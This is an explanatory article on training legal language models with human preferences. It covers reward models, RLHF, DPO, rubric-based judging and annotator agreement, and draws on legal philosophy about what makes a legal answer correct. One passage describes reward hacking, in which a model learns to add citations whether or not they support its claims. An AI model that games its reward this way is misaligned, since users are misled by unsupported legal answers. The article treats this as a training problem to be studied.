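# Training legal language models on human preferences, and who is qualified to judge legal answers

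## What does it mean to train a legal language model on human preferences?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible token, selects one and adds it to the text. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web. After this stage, it can continue almost any document but answers questions unreliably. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large untuned model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with a governor, a senator, an executive order and a note on the calendar of 2009. Developers turn such a model into a usable assistant through post-training, which includes learning from human preferences.

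A legal language model is a language model that developers have adapted for legal work, though people also ask general models legal questions. Many of these questions are interpretation tasks, in which the model must apply a statute, contract or precedent to a set of facts, or say what one of its terms means. For example, a user might ask whether a lease clause against "pets" covers a guide dog, or how long "reasonable notice" is under a supply contract that has run for nine years.

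Some legal tasks have reference answers against which a model's output can be checked. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, scored predictions of prison terms by deducting one point from 100 for each month of difference from the reference sentence. Where such a check exists, a developer can reward the model for passing it. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert describes it as the newest kind of post-training. According to *LEXREWARD* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning for legal models currently uses almost entirely checks of this kind, applied to a predicted charge, statute or sum of money.

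No such check exists for the nine-year supply contract. One court might settle on ninety days and another on six months, and much of an answer's value lies in its reasons anyway. A developer can still show someone two answers and ask which is better.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started from the observation that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor write down as a formula. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and their contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make a related point about text in *Direct Preference Optimization*: relative judgements are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. Comparison probably saves less effort in law,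 because a person who compares two answers on administrative procedure still has to know the procedure or look it up. For Huang and colleagues, five master's students in law spent a total of 560 hours checking candidates to produce 1,331 verified pairs, or about 25 minutes per verified pair.

In work on reward models, "legal preference" means a human preference between responses to a legal query, as Huang and colleagues spell out. A lawyer might instead take the phrase to mean a judge's ideological leaning.

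### From a question to a preference pair

A judicial examination question from the benchmark of Huang and colleagues is an example of the raw material. An emergency management bureau fined a company 70,000 yuan because its welders lacked certificates, and the company failed to overturn the fine through administrative reconsideration. What should the bureau do if the company does not pay on time?

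According to Answer A, the bureau may add 3% of the original fine per day, capped at 70,000 yuan. The bureau should send a written demand before seeking enforcement, and if the company neither sues nor complies, the bureau should apply to a court. Answer B gives the same three steps as a numbered list. It explains what the written demand should contain, but says only that the daily surcharge generally stays within some proportion of the fine. The benchmark marks A as the better answer. The two answers and the mark make a preference pair.

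A is incomplete. The examination solution also requires the demand to state the amount, the method of payment and the deadline, which A omits and B gets partly right. Neither answer mentions the three months that the solution gives the bureau to go to court. The pair records only that A beats B, not by how much, why, or whether A would satisfy an examiner. A is also shorter than B and has no numbered list, so a training procedure cannot tell from this one label whether A won for its brevity or for stating the rate. Only a large number of varied pairs can separate the two explanations.

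The standard way of using such pairs to improve a model dates from 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) described how OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to questions, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model then generated several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to build a reward model, which they then used to train the language model further on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. These models are now old, but the same sequence of steps is still used.

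Anyone collecting preferences has to decide how to handle ties. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. Huang and colleagues built pairs only from answers whose scores were at least 10% apart. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out the close calls, which may be where lawyers would most like help.

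### The reward model

During training, a language model generates far more answers than people could compare, so developers train a reward model on the comparisons people have made and use it in place of human judges. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number for a question and answer, instead of probabilities for the next token.

To connect those numbers with human choices, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the predicted probability that a judge picks A is

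$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where e is the constant 2.718. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the right-hand side comes to 1/(1 + 0.449), and the predicted preference for A is 69%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap between two players' points gives the odds that one will beat the other.

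Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the judge chose A, as predicted, and 1.17 if the judge chose B. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the scores.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that the predicted preferences stay the same if the reward is increased by any quantity that depends only on the question. A reward score therefore measures an answer only relative to other answers to the same question. A score of 1.2 on the welding question cannot be compared with a score of 0.9 on a question about divorce, and if both answers to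 a question misstate the law, one of them still gets the higher score.

The formula also handles human error poorly, since it predicts a near-certain choice when the gap is wide, but people make mistakes at any gap. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that one response in ten was random. Neither version distinguishes mistakes from real disagreement among lawyers, which is important where the law is unsettled.

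### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that if this training is unrestrained, the language model may exploit the imperfections and end up producing nonsensical text. For example, if the people judging legal answers tended to choose those with more citations, the reward model could learn to reward citations for their own sake, and the language model would then add more of them whether or not they supported its claims.

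The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a question, y is an answer, r is the reward model's score, and 𝔼 is the average over questions and the answers the model generates. π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it produces answer y to question x. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the penalty for each unit of difference.

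For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). If β is 0.1 and training has made answer A twenty times more probable than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3 and the penalty is 0.3, which reduces A's score from 1.2 to 0.9. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves some variety in its answers instead of letting it collapse onto one high-scoring answer. But the penalty contains no information about law. If the starting model habitually gives the wrong surcharge, the penalty discourages correcting that habit just as it would discourage making it worse.

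The algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically needs an additional model, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and credits each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Cai and colleagues use GRPO with reward models for Chinese law.

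A reward model can also be useful without further training of the language model. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes this as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues used it with four answers per question to see whether better reward models pick better legal answers.

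### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF takes a lot of computing power because several large models have to run together, and it can be unstable. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way to train for the same objective without a separate reward model.

The derivation is short. For any reward r, mathematicians already knew the best possible solution to the RLHF objective above: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation around. If π is the best model for some reward, then that reward must equal

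$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term is hopeless to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, and in the difference that term cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices made entirely out of the language model's own probabilities, so that the language model itself can be fitted to the pairs. The loss to minimise is

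$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The answer the judge preferred is y_w (the winner), and the other is y_l (the loser). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), from the Bradley–Terry formula, turns a difference into a probability. As before, x is the question, π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, and β sets how strongly π is tied to π_ref. 𝔼 is now the average over all the preference pairs in the data.

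At the first step π and π_ref are identical, so both fractions equal one, both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is one half, and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made answer A twice as probable as it was at the start and answer B half as probable. The expression in the large brackets is then 0.14, the predicted preference for A rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with larger steps for pairs the model currently puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

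"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by present standards, and reported results at least as good as those of PPO in summarisation and dialogue. According to Lambert, DPO spread from late 2023, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, and dominated openly published training recipes through 2024. The main innovation has since been in verifiable rewards, and preference training is now one stage among several. Lambert also argues that preference training mostly changes a model's style and improves its capability less, though he rejects the idea that post-training as a whole is superficial. This is a concern for legal models, because a lawyer may prefer an answer that gives the correct rate of surcharge, but the model could learn the answer's crisp, confident style instead.

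### LLM judges, rubrics and reference answers

Some of the judgments behind "human" preferences now come from LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to grade or compare answers. Huang and colleagues prompted theirs to act as an impartial legal expert, explain its comparison briefly, disregard the order and length of the two answers, and finish with a verdict for one of them. Because such models tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. An LLM judge can serve as a reward model during training, although it gives its verdict in words, whereas the design described earlier outputs only a number.

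Human and machine judges may use a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is one that the graders treat as correct, such as an examination solution or a court's ruling. A rubric is a written list of criteria. The rubric for the welding question has three entries: a written demand that gives the amount, method and deadline; a surcharge of 3% a day, which the bureau must announce to the company and which may not exceed the fine; and an application to the local court within three months, because the bureau has no power to enforce the fine itself. With this rubric, a grader can give answer A credit for the second entry and part of the third, whereas a grader with only the reference answer might mark both answers "incomplete".

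Rubric scores are easy to turn into preference pairs, and much legal preference data is now made this way. In the benchmark of Huang and colleagues, annotators with legal training wrote the rubrics, a commercial model scored most of the answers against them, and the law students then confirmed or rejected the resulting pairs. Huang and colleagues trained their own reward models on a separate set of about 39,000 pairs, which GPT-5.2 scored with the help of a reference answer. Cai and colleagues paired answers by rubric scores that came from fixed rules or from an LLM judge. Human judgement entered through the criteria, which legal experts had helped to draw up.

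A model trained on human preferences takes on the standards of the people who supply the judgements. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to human values in any broader sense. The contractors had not written most of the questions and had to guess what the customer wanted. A law student who compares two answers to a stranger's question about a lease must also guess what the stranger wanted.

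### Measuring agreement between judges

When two judges often choose differently, the choice of which one supplies the data matters a great deal. The simplest measure of their consistency is raw agreement, the share of cases in which both give the same verdict. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models correctly predicted 72% of new choices by the contractors who had supplied the training data. A reward model is unlikely to predict judges' choices much more often than the judges agree with one another.

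Raw agreement flatters, because judges who guess will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Take two lawyers who each read 100 answers and mark them acceptable or not. They agree on 80, and each accepts 70. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both would reject in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

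Correcting for chance agreement can change the result drastically. If the two lawyers were more lenient, so that each accepted 90 of the 100 answers, and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be −0.11. They would not both reject any of the same answers. Raw agreement of 80% therefore means little unless we know how often each judge accepts an answer, and a kappa of 0.52 in one study may not reflect the same consistency as a kappa of 0.52 in another where nearly all the answers were good. Neither number measures correctness, because two lawyers who learned the same mistaken rule about surcharges will agree on every answer that depends on it.

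## What makes a legal answer correct?

Two lawyers who agree can both be wrong only if there is a standard for correct answers besides their agreement. For the welding fine, that standard is easy to find because the law sets the surcharge at 3% a day. For many other questions, legal philosophers have argued for more than a century about what the standard is, and some have doubted that one exists.

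Legal philosophers often use the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. Suppose users ask a legal model whether the rule keeps out a car, an ambulance on an emergency call and a skateboard. For each, the model gives two answers, "kept out" and "allowed in", with reasons, and an annotator must choose the better one. Which answer the annotator should choose depends on what they think law is.

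### Settled words and the purpose behind them

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) used a rule banning vehicles from a park to argue that general words can regulate behaviour only if they plainly apply to some standard instance. Hart called this the core of settled meaning, and a car falls within the core of "vehicle". A penumbra of debatable cases surrounds the core, and these cases share some features with the standard case but lack others. Hart's examples were bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes, and a skateboard would surely be another.

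Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because it does not determine how to classify a skateboard. Hart wrote that "fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded." Somebody has to classify them, and that decision can be sound without being logically conclusive if it serves the aims of the rule. Hart kept the distinction between core and penumbra in *The Concept of Law* (1961). As the legal philosopher Brian Bix recounts, Hart argued there that legal rules, whether from a legislature or a past case, characteristically have a core of plain meaning.

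On this view the car has a definite label, "kept out", and an annotator who marks the other answer has made a mistake. An annotator may also prefer one answer about the skateboard for the quality of its reasons, but the skateboard has no definite label, so somebody else could reasonably have decided differently.

Such a decision needs a standard. Hart pointed out that a speaker who says "ought" is applying some standard of criticism, which need not be moral. For example, a poisoner whose victim survives may say that he ought to have given her a second dose. The word "better", on which every preference pair depends, works the same way. Annotators learn little from an instruction to mark the better answer about skateboards unless it names the standard.

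Hart also described a judge who decides badly by picking out three features of an ordinary car (it normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself) and treating anything with all three, and nothing else, as a vehicle in every context. This judge would have to ban an electric toy car and let in bicycles and aeroplanes. A rubric with the same three criteria would ban an electric skateboard and allow an ordinary one, whatever the town was trying to protect.

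The ambulance is more awkward for Hart than the skateboard. It is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, so it seems to belong to the core, and the label would have to be "kept out" unless another rule, such as an exemption for emergency services, allows it in. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) raised a similar case in his reply to Hart, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He asked whether the core or the penumbra includes a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller believed that Hart let the ordinary meaning of individual words determine the core.

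Fuller thought the car is an easy case for a different reason. Whether the town wanted quiet or to protect people on foot, a noisy car defeats the aim, so nobody needs to ask which aim the town had. He then imagined a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger slept, yet Fuller suggested that a judge could fine the man with the blanket and remain faithful to the law.

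By this reasoning the ambulance is "allowed in", and the skateboard is kept out if the rule is meant to protect walkers but not if it is meant to reduce exhaust fumes. An annotator therefore needs more than the wording of the sign to choose a label. Fuller made the same point with the fragment "All improvements must be promptly reported to". The word "improvements" means almost nothing until the reader learns whether the report goes to the head nurse or to the town planning authority.

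Fuller's examples show that people can agree on what a word means and still misapply a rule, but they show less about whether words matter. A judge might stretch the station statute to cover the man with the blanket, but no plausible account of its purpose would let her fine someone for eating a sandwich on the same bench. A rule's purpose can also be as debatable as its words, especially when the council had several purposes in mind.

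### Right answers to hard questions

Ronald Dworkin rejected Hart's view that a judge must make new law to decide the skateboard case. In "Hard Cases" (1975), he argued that when no rule settles a dispute, the judge must still decide it by the principles that best justify the community's existing statutes, precedents and institutions. One such principle is that nobody may profit from their own wrong. Because this task exceeds any real judge's powers, Dworkin imagined a superhuman judge called Hercules. In the skateboard case, Hercules might weigh the town's authority over shared spaces against the principle that people deserve fair warning before the state punishes them.

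*No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978; reprinted in *A Matter of Principle*, 1985) responds to critics who said that some legal questions have no right answer. Dworkin considered that this could mean there is a third status between having a legal duty and not having one, or that in some cases it is true neither that a duty exists nor that it doesn't. Neither idea fits easily with how courts work, since a claimant who cannot establish a duty loses. A University of Oxford Faculty of Law post (2024) accepts that a contractual duty either exists or does not, but objects that Dworkin misdescribed his opponents, because a legal proposition can fail for two different reasons. Farago (1980), in *Judicial Cybernetics*, concluded that the right-answer thesis fails altogether and that its failure gives the rest of Dworkin's theory a sounder basis.

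If Dworkin was right, each of the three objects has one correct label, even if nobody can prove what it is, so when annotators disagree about the skateboard, some of them are mistaken. On Hart's view, they may disagree without any of them being mistaken.

The difference affects what training does to a close question. Suppose that 60 of 100 practising lawyers prefer "kept out" (answer A) and 40 prefer "allowed in" (answer B), and that a reward model reproduces this split exactly. The best solution to the RLHF objective then satisfies

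$$\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the last factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the majority's answer about 58 times as often as the other. A follower of Dworkin could accept this if the majority is right more often than wrong, but to a follower of Hart, training has turned a narrow split over an open choice into near-certainty. Setting β to 1 would preserve the lawyers' proportions, but also more of the starting model's errors on settled questions.

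### What the court will do

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, proposed a test that avoids arguments about right answers. He said that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else should look at it as a bad man does. The bad man wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him and does not care about principles. For Holmes, the law consisted of prophecies about what the courts would do. A lawyer leaves out that the client wore a white hat when he made the contract because the hat will not change how the court acts.

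Holmes gave the example of a lecture contract that doesn't say when the lecture is due. One party expects it within a week, while the other assumes he can take as long as he likes to prepare. The court requires it within a reasonable time, and both are bound by that even though neither had it in mind. A client who asks about "reasonable notice" is in much the same position.

Holmes would label the car "kept out", because the driver will have to pay. He would label the ambulance "allowed in", because a prosecutor is very unlikely to charge the crew. For the skateboard, the natural label is a probability, such as a 70% chance of a fine. Some benchmarks, such as that of Huang and colleagues, already treat legal questions as predictions of what a court will do. They score a predicted prison term by its distance from the court's sentence.

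Clients often pay for a prediction of what a court will do, but a judge deciding the skateboard case cannot settle it by forecasting her own decision. Prediction also reproduces whatever the court does badly. If the local magistrate fines teenagers and lets adults go, an accurate forecast depends on the rider's age, though the rule does not mention it. Holmes himself confined the bad man's viewpoint to learning and understanding the law, and acknowledged that there were wider viewpoints.

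### Sound methods that lead to opposite results

The legal realists, a loose group of American scholars most prominent in the 1930s, studied what courts actually did and distrusted the logic in the courts' opinions. In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision*, the realist Karl Llewellyn (1950) counted 26 different ways that a good state court handled its own precedents in a single day's opinions, and he considered all of them correct. He thought a disputed issue of law has "two, three, or ten" available correct answers, and the court always has to select one.

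Llewellyn showed the same thing for statutes by setting out the accepted rules of interpretation in opposing pairs, which he called thrust and parry. Under one rule, a statute cannot go beyond its text, but under the opposing rule, a court may apply it beyond its text to achieve its purpose. A lawyer for the skateboarder would cite the first rule, and the town would cite the second. For the ambulance, the town could argue that a clearly stated purpose leaves no room for interpretation, and the crew could reply that courts may look for the real purpose behind the stated one.

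An annotator who followed Llewellyn could mark both skateboard answers as technically correct, but would then have to choose the one that made better sense of the situation. But Llewellyn thought a technique was correct only when a court used it for what it honestly saw as the sense of the case. The ambulance is therefore allowed in, because by 1950, he wrote, even the literal application of a well-established rule was incorrect where it made no sense, unless the court felt that its office forced it to apply the rule.

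Llewellyn also estimated that in about six out of ten appealed cases, the court sees the sense of the matter so clearly that lining up the authorities is nearly automatic. He had gone further in 1930, when he wrote that what officials do about disputes is the law itself. As Hart notes, he later called these "unhappy words" and a very partial statement of the truth.

### Four targets for a label

Because the philosophers disagree, a developer could use a label to record any of several things, which coincide for the car but can differ for the skateboard. In a hypothetical town, an ordinance bans vehicles from the park without defining the word. A state statute defines "vehicle" to exclude anything moved by human power, and this definition applies to local ordinances unless the context requires otherwise. The ordinance's preamble mentions the safety of walkers. The local magistrate has fined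 every skateboarder who has come before her, and no one has appealed because the fine is only $40.

| What the label records | Answer marked as better | Where the label could come from |
|---|---|---|
| What the sources require | Allowed in, because the state definition excludes skateboards | Someone who has found and read all the provisions |
| What a court would decide | Expect a $40 fine | The magistrate's past rulings |
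| What experts find defensible | Either, depending on how much weight the preamble deserves | Several legal experts working separately |
| What the reader finds most useful | Leave the board at home, or use the skate park across the road | The person who asked |

A good lawyer would probably tell the client all four. But an annotator comparing two answers has to weigh the four against each other, and the label does not record how. If one annotator rewards the accurate reading of the state statute and another rewards the warning about the fine, their labels will conflict even though they agree on every fact about the town.

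The reader's preference is the easiest label to collect and can differ most from the other three. Eliza Mik's *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, cites an experiment by Samia Kabir and colleagues on programming questions. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Polite language and a textbook style helped wrong answers seem right. The study dates from 2023 and had only 12 participants, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models, but people without legal training are just as poorly placed to check an answer about the state definition of a vehicle.

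### Jurisdiction, date and the authority of a ruling

A case about a stolen aeroplane shows how much the correct answer to a legal question depends on place and time. A US statute of 1919 made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and defined the term to include any self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. McBoyle had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. A trial court convicted him, and a court of appeals upheld the conviction in 1930, with one judge dissenting. The Supreme Court reversed it in 1931. Justice Holmes wrote that the statute's words would make most people picture something that moves on land. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945.

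The question "Does the statute cover a stolen aeroplane?" therefore has no correct answer without a date. Congress changed the law for the future, whereas the Supreme Court held that the statute had never covered aeroplanes and that the lower courts had been wrong. A model would learn a mistake from a training set that contains the 1930 ruling without its later history, and outdated law from one that stops at the 1931 ruling.

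The law also varies by place. One state may count a skateboard as a vehicle when the next does not, so two answers that contradict each other can both be right for different users. If the question in a preference pair does not name the jurisdiction, the annotator has to guess it, and most will probably guess their own.

Methods of interpretation change too. According to Llewellyn, American courts between about 1820 and 1850 read most statutes freely to carry out the statutes' purpose. He wrote that courts read them literally between about 1880 and 1910 and had been returning to the older style since 1920. He thought a court could properly read "vehicle" in an 1840 statute to include a car, or even a hydroplane without wheels. A model trained on two centuries of rulings learns from all these styles.

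McBoyle's conviction was binding until a higher court set it aside. A legal system makes rulings binding because of who issues them, regardless of how well they are reasoned, since disputes have to end and people need to know where they stand. Appeals on points of law make sense only because a court can get the law wrong. Hart observed that even the harshest critics of a mechanical decision call it bad law rather than deny that it is law.

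No other court can overrule the highest courts, but they can correct their own errors. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours by five votes to four. Holmes dissented, and in the 1930s the Court abandoned the majority's approach. Before *Lochner*, Holmes had written that people wrongly treat judicial dissent as if one side had made an arithmetic error. He thought that such a decision could only "embody the preference of a given body in a given time and place". Dworkin would reply that one side in *Lochner* was mistaken about the law. On either account, the vote decided the case but didn't establish which side had the better argument.

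### When the only reference answer is a ruling or an exam solution

A grader in 1905 who used the *Lochner* ruling as the reference answer would have failed an essay that made Holmes's argument and passed a careless one that guessed the result. The grader would also have treated the five-to-four vote like a unanimous one, although the narrow margin would have been among the most important facts about the case for a lawyer advising another state on its labour laws.

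A ruling also answers only the question the parties brought. Courts work from the facts they found and the arguments counsel made, and a user's facts will differ, so someone has to decide how far the ruling extends. Llewellyn explains that lawyers have two accepted ways to do this. They may confine a case to what was strictly necessary for its result, or apply the rule the court announced wherever the reason for it applies. If a court fined a man for riding a moped in the park, the ruling might cover only mopeds, anything with a motor, or anything that endangers pedestrians.

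This complicates a distinction Mik relies on. She contrasts open-ended questions with factual ones, which have a single correct answer that anyone can verify. Her factual questions include whether a case exists, when the court decided it and what the majority ruled. The first two fit this description. The third has a single answer if it means who won, but may have several if it means what the case stands for.

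Examination solutions have a different weakness, which is that they favour settled points and tidy facts, because examiners write questions they can mark. The people in these questions don't forget to mention the date of a letter or ask whether a claim is worth the cost. A model can learn well from the solution to the welding question what the bureau must do. The solution doesn't cover whether the bureau would accept payment in instalments, which the company's owner might prefer to know.

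One remedy is to keep several reference answers, or to store the dissent, the vote and the later history with the ruling. A grader could then accept a well-argued answer that reaches the minority's conclusion, if it also states which side won. For predicting outcomes, the ruling alone is enough, because it is the fact to be predicted.

### Is there any truth to align to?

A sceptic might conclude from all this that preference training in law has no correct answers to learn from, and that the labels record only the tastes of whoever supplied them. Much of this argument can be found in Mik, who argues that two eminent judges can rely on the same law and reach opposite conclusions, so an open-ended question may have no single "legal ground truth" against which to check a model's answer. She suggests asking whether such answers are feasible, meaning within the range of possible legal approaches,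 instead of whether they are correct. She cites *No Right Answer?* for the view that most cases lack a single correct answer, although Dworkin wrote the essay to argue the opposite.

The sceptic's conclusion goes too far, and Mik does not draw it herself. Many legal questions are settled. Hart thought that American lawyers had become preoccupied with the penumbra, and he insisted that even if a rule has borderlines "there must first be lines". According to course notes from Pomona College, most laws apply quite clearly, which is why people find them fairly easy to follow. Llewellyn's figure of six cases in ten is stronger evidence of this than it looks, because he was describing appeals, and people seldom pay for an appeal when the answer is obvious.

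None of this shows what share of users' questions are settled. Users may ask mostly when they are unsure, and while some of them have not read the rule, others have problems on which law professors would disagree. Researchers have to measure how often legal experts disagree. But many errors can be identified without a theory of law. Mik reports a study in which Matthew Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked models verifiable questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. ChatGPT 3.5 gave false information 69% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Both models are long out of date, but Hart, Dworkin, Holmes and Llewellyn would all have considered their invented answers wrong.

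Open questions can also have plainly bad answers. Mik's example is the claim that contracts require *mens rea*, the guilty mind that is an element of many crimes. An answer about the skateboard is bad if it invents a precedent, applies another state's definition, overlooks the preamble or says the matter is beyond doubt. An annotator who ranks such an answer below a careful one has identified a legal error, whichever outcome the careful answer favours. When both answers are feasible, the ranking can still reflect a real difference, such as a fairer account of the opposing argument, but it cannot show which outcome is the law unless Dworkin was right that such questions have a correct answer.

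The range of feasible answers has no sharp boundary, and it changes over time. Reading "vehicle" to cover a wheelless hydroplane would have puzzled a lawyer in 1840. Mik expects experienced lawyers, professors and judges to notice more departures from the feasible range than students do, and people without legal training to notice the fewest. Annotators will therefore accept some bad answers and reject some unusual ones that a court would accept. These are labeling errors, which are possible only because whether an answer is feasible doesn't depend on how an annotator labels it.

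A model can also be right or wrong about whether a legal question is open. For example, anyone with access to the case reports can check the claim "No appellate court in this state has decided whether a skateboard is a vehicle." Its accuracy doesn't depend on how a court later rules or whether the model goes on to recommend an answer.

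## Does preference training improve legal answers?

Developers usually train a model on preferences after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. To measure what the preferences add, researchers have to compare the fine-tuned model with the same model after preference training. If they use the model from before fine-tuning as the baseline, the result also includes the effect of the example answers. Researchers working on legal models have not always used the fine-tuned model as the baseline, and where they have, the gains are uneven.

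### SaulLM and its longer answers

*SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to use preference training on large legal models, which are now outdated. The researchers started from two openly available Mixtral models with 54 and 141 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained these models further on about 520 billion tokens of mostly legal text, fine-tuned them on instructions, and then applied DPO.

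The researchers used software to generate legal scenarios with competing responses, and a Mixtral model chose the better response in each pair based on factual accuracy, relevance and logical coherence. They combined these pairs with two general preference datasets, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the legal pairs.

Colombo and colleagues tested the 54-billion-parameter model on LegalBench-Instruct, a set of mostly American legal reasoning tasks with a prescribed answer format. They report that DPO improved the model on most tasks, including those on issues, rules, conclusions and rhetoric, but that scores fell on some interpretation tasks. They attribute the decline mainly to a limitation of the benchmark, because they found that the model had become wordier and that the grading script often could not find the answer in the longer text.

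This explanation is plausible, because a script looking for "yes" or "no" will mark a correct answer wrong if the model opens with a paragraph on the purpose of the clause. But the researchers do not report how many of the lost points came from unreadable answers, and they did not regrade those answers by hand, so some of the decline could be legal error. A wordier answer can also qualify its conclusion until no reader could tell which way it goes, especially on questions of interpretation. And a lawyer who asked for one word could reasonably object to a page, however the script grades it.

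The explanation also does not account for why the answers got longer. The Mixtral judge may have favoured longer responses, in which case DPO would have trained the model to write them. Colombo and colleagues did not test this.

The paper's results by category are also less favourable than its description of them. In two of the five categories, the model got worse on most tasks (62.5% and 55.6%). The paper describes every category except Interpretation as improved, so at least one of those two was described as improved despite having more losses than gains. Its average score could still have risen, because these percentages don't reflect the size of each change. The additional pretraining on legal text had a steadier effect, raising scores by about 7% both after fine-tuning and after DPO, and helping in every category.

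### Summaries of Icelandic court rulings

In the Reykjavik University study *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) trained two models to summarise rulings of Iceland's Supreme Court and had lawyers review the output. GPT-SW3, with 1.3 billion parameters, had been trained on Nordic languages, and Llama 2, with 7 billion, mostly on English. The researchers then trained both on about 2,000 rulings with summaries written by lawyers.

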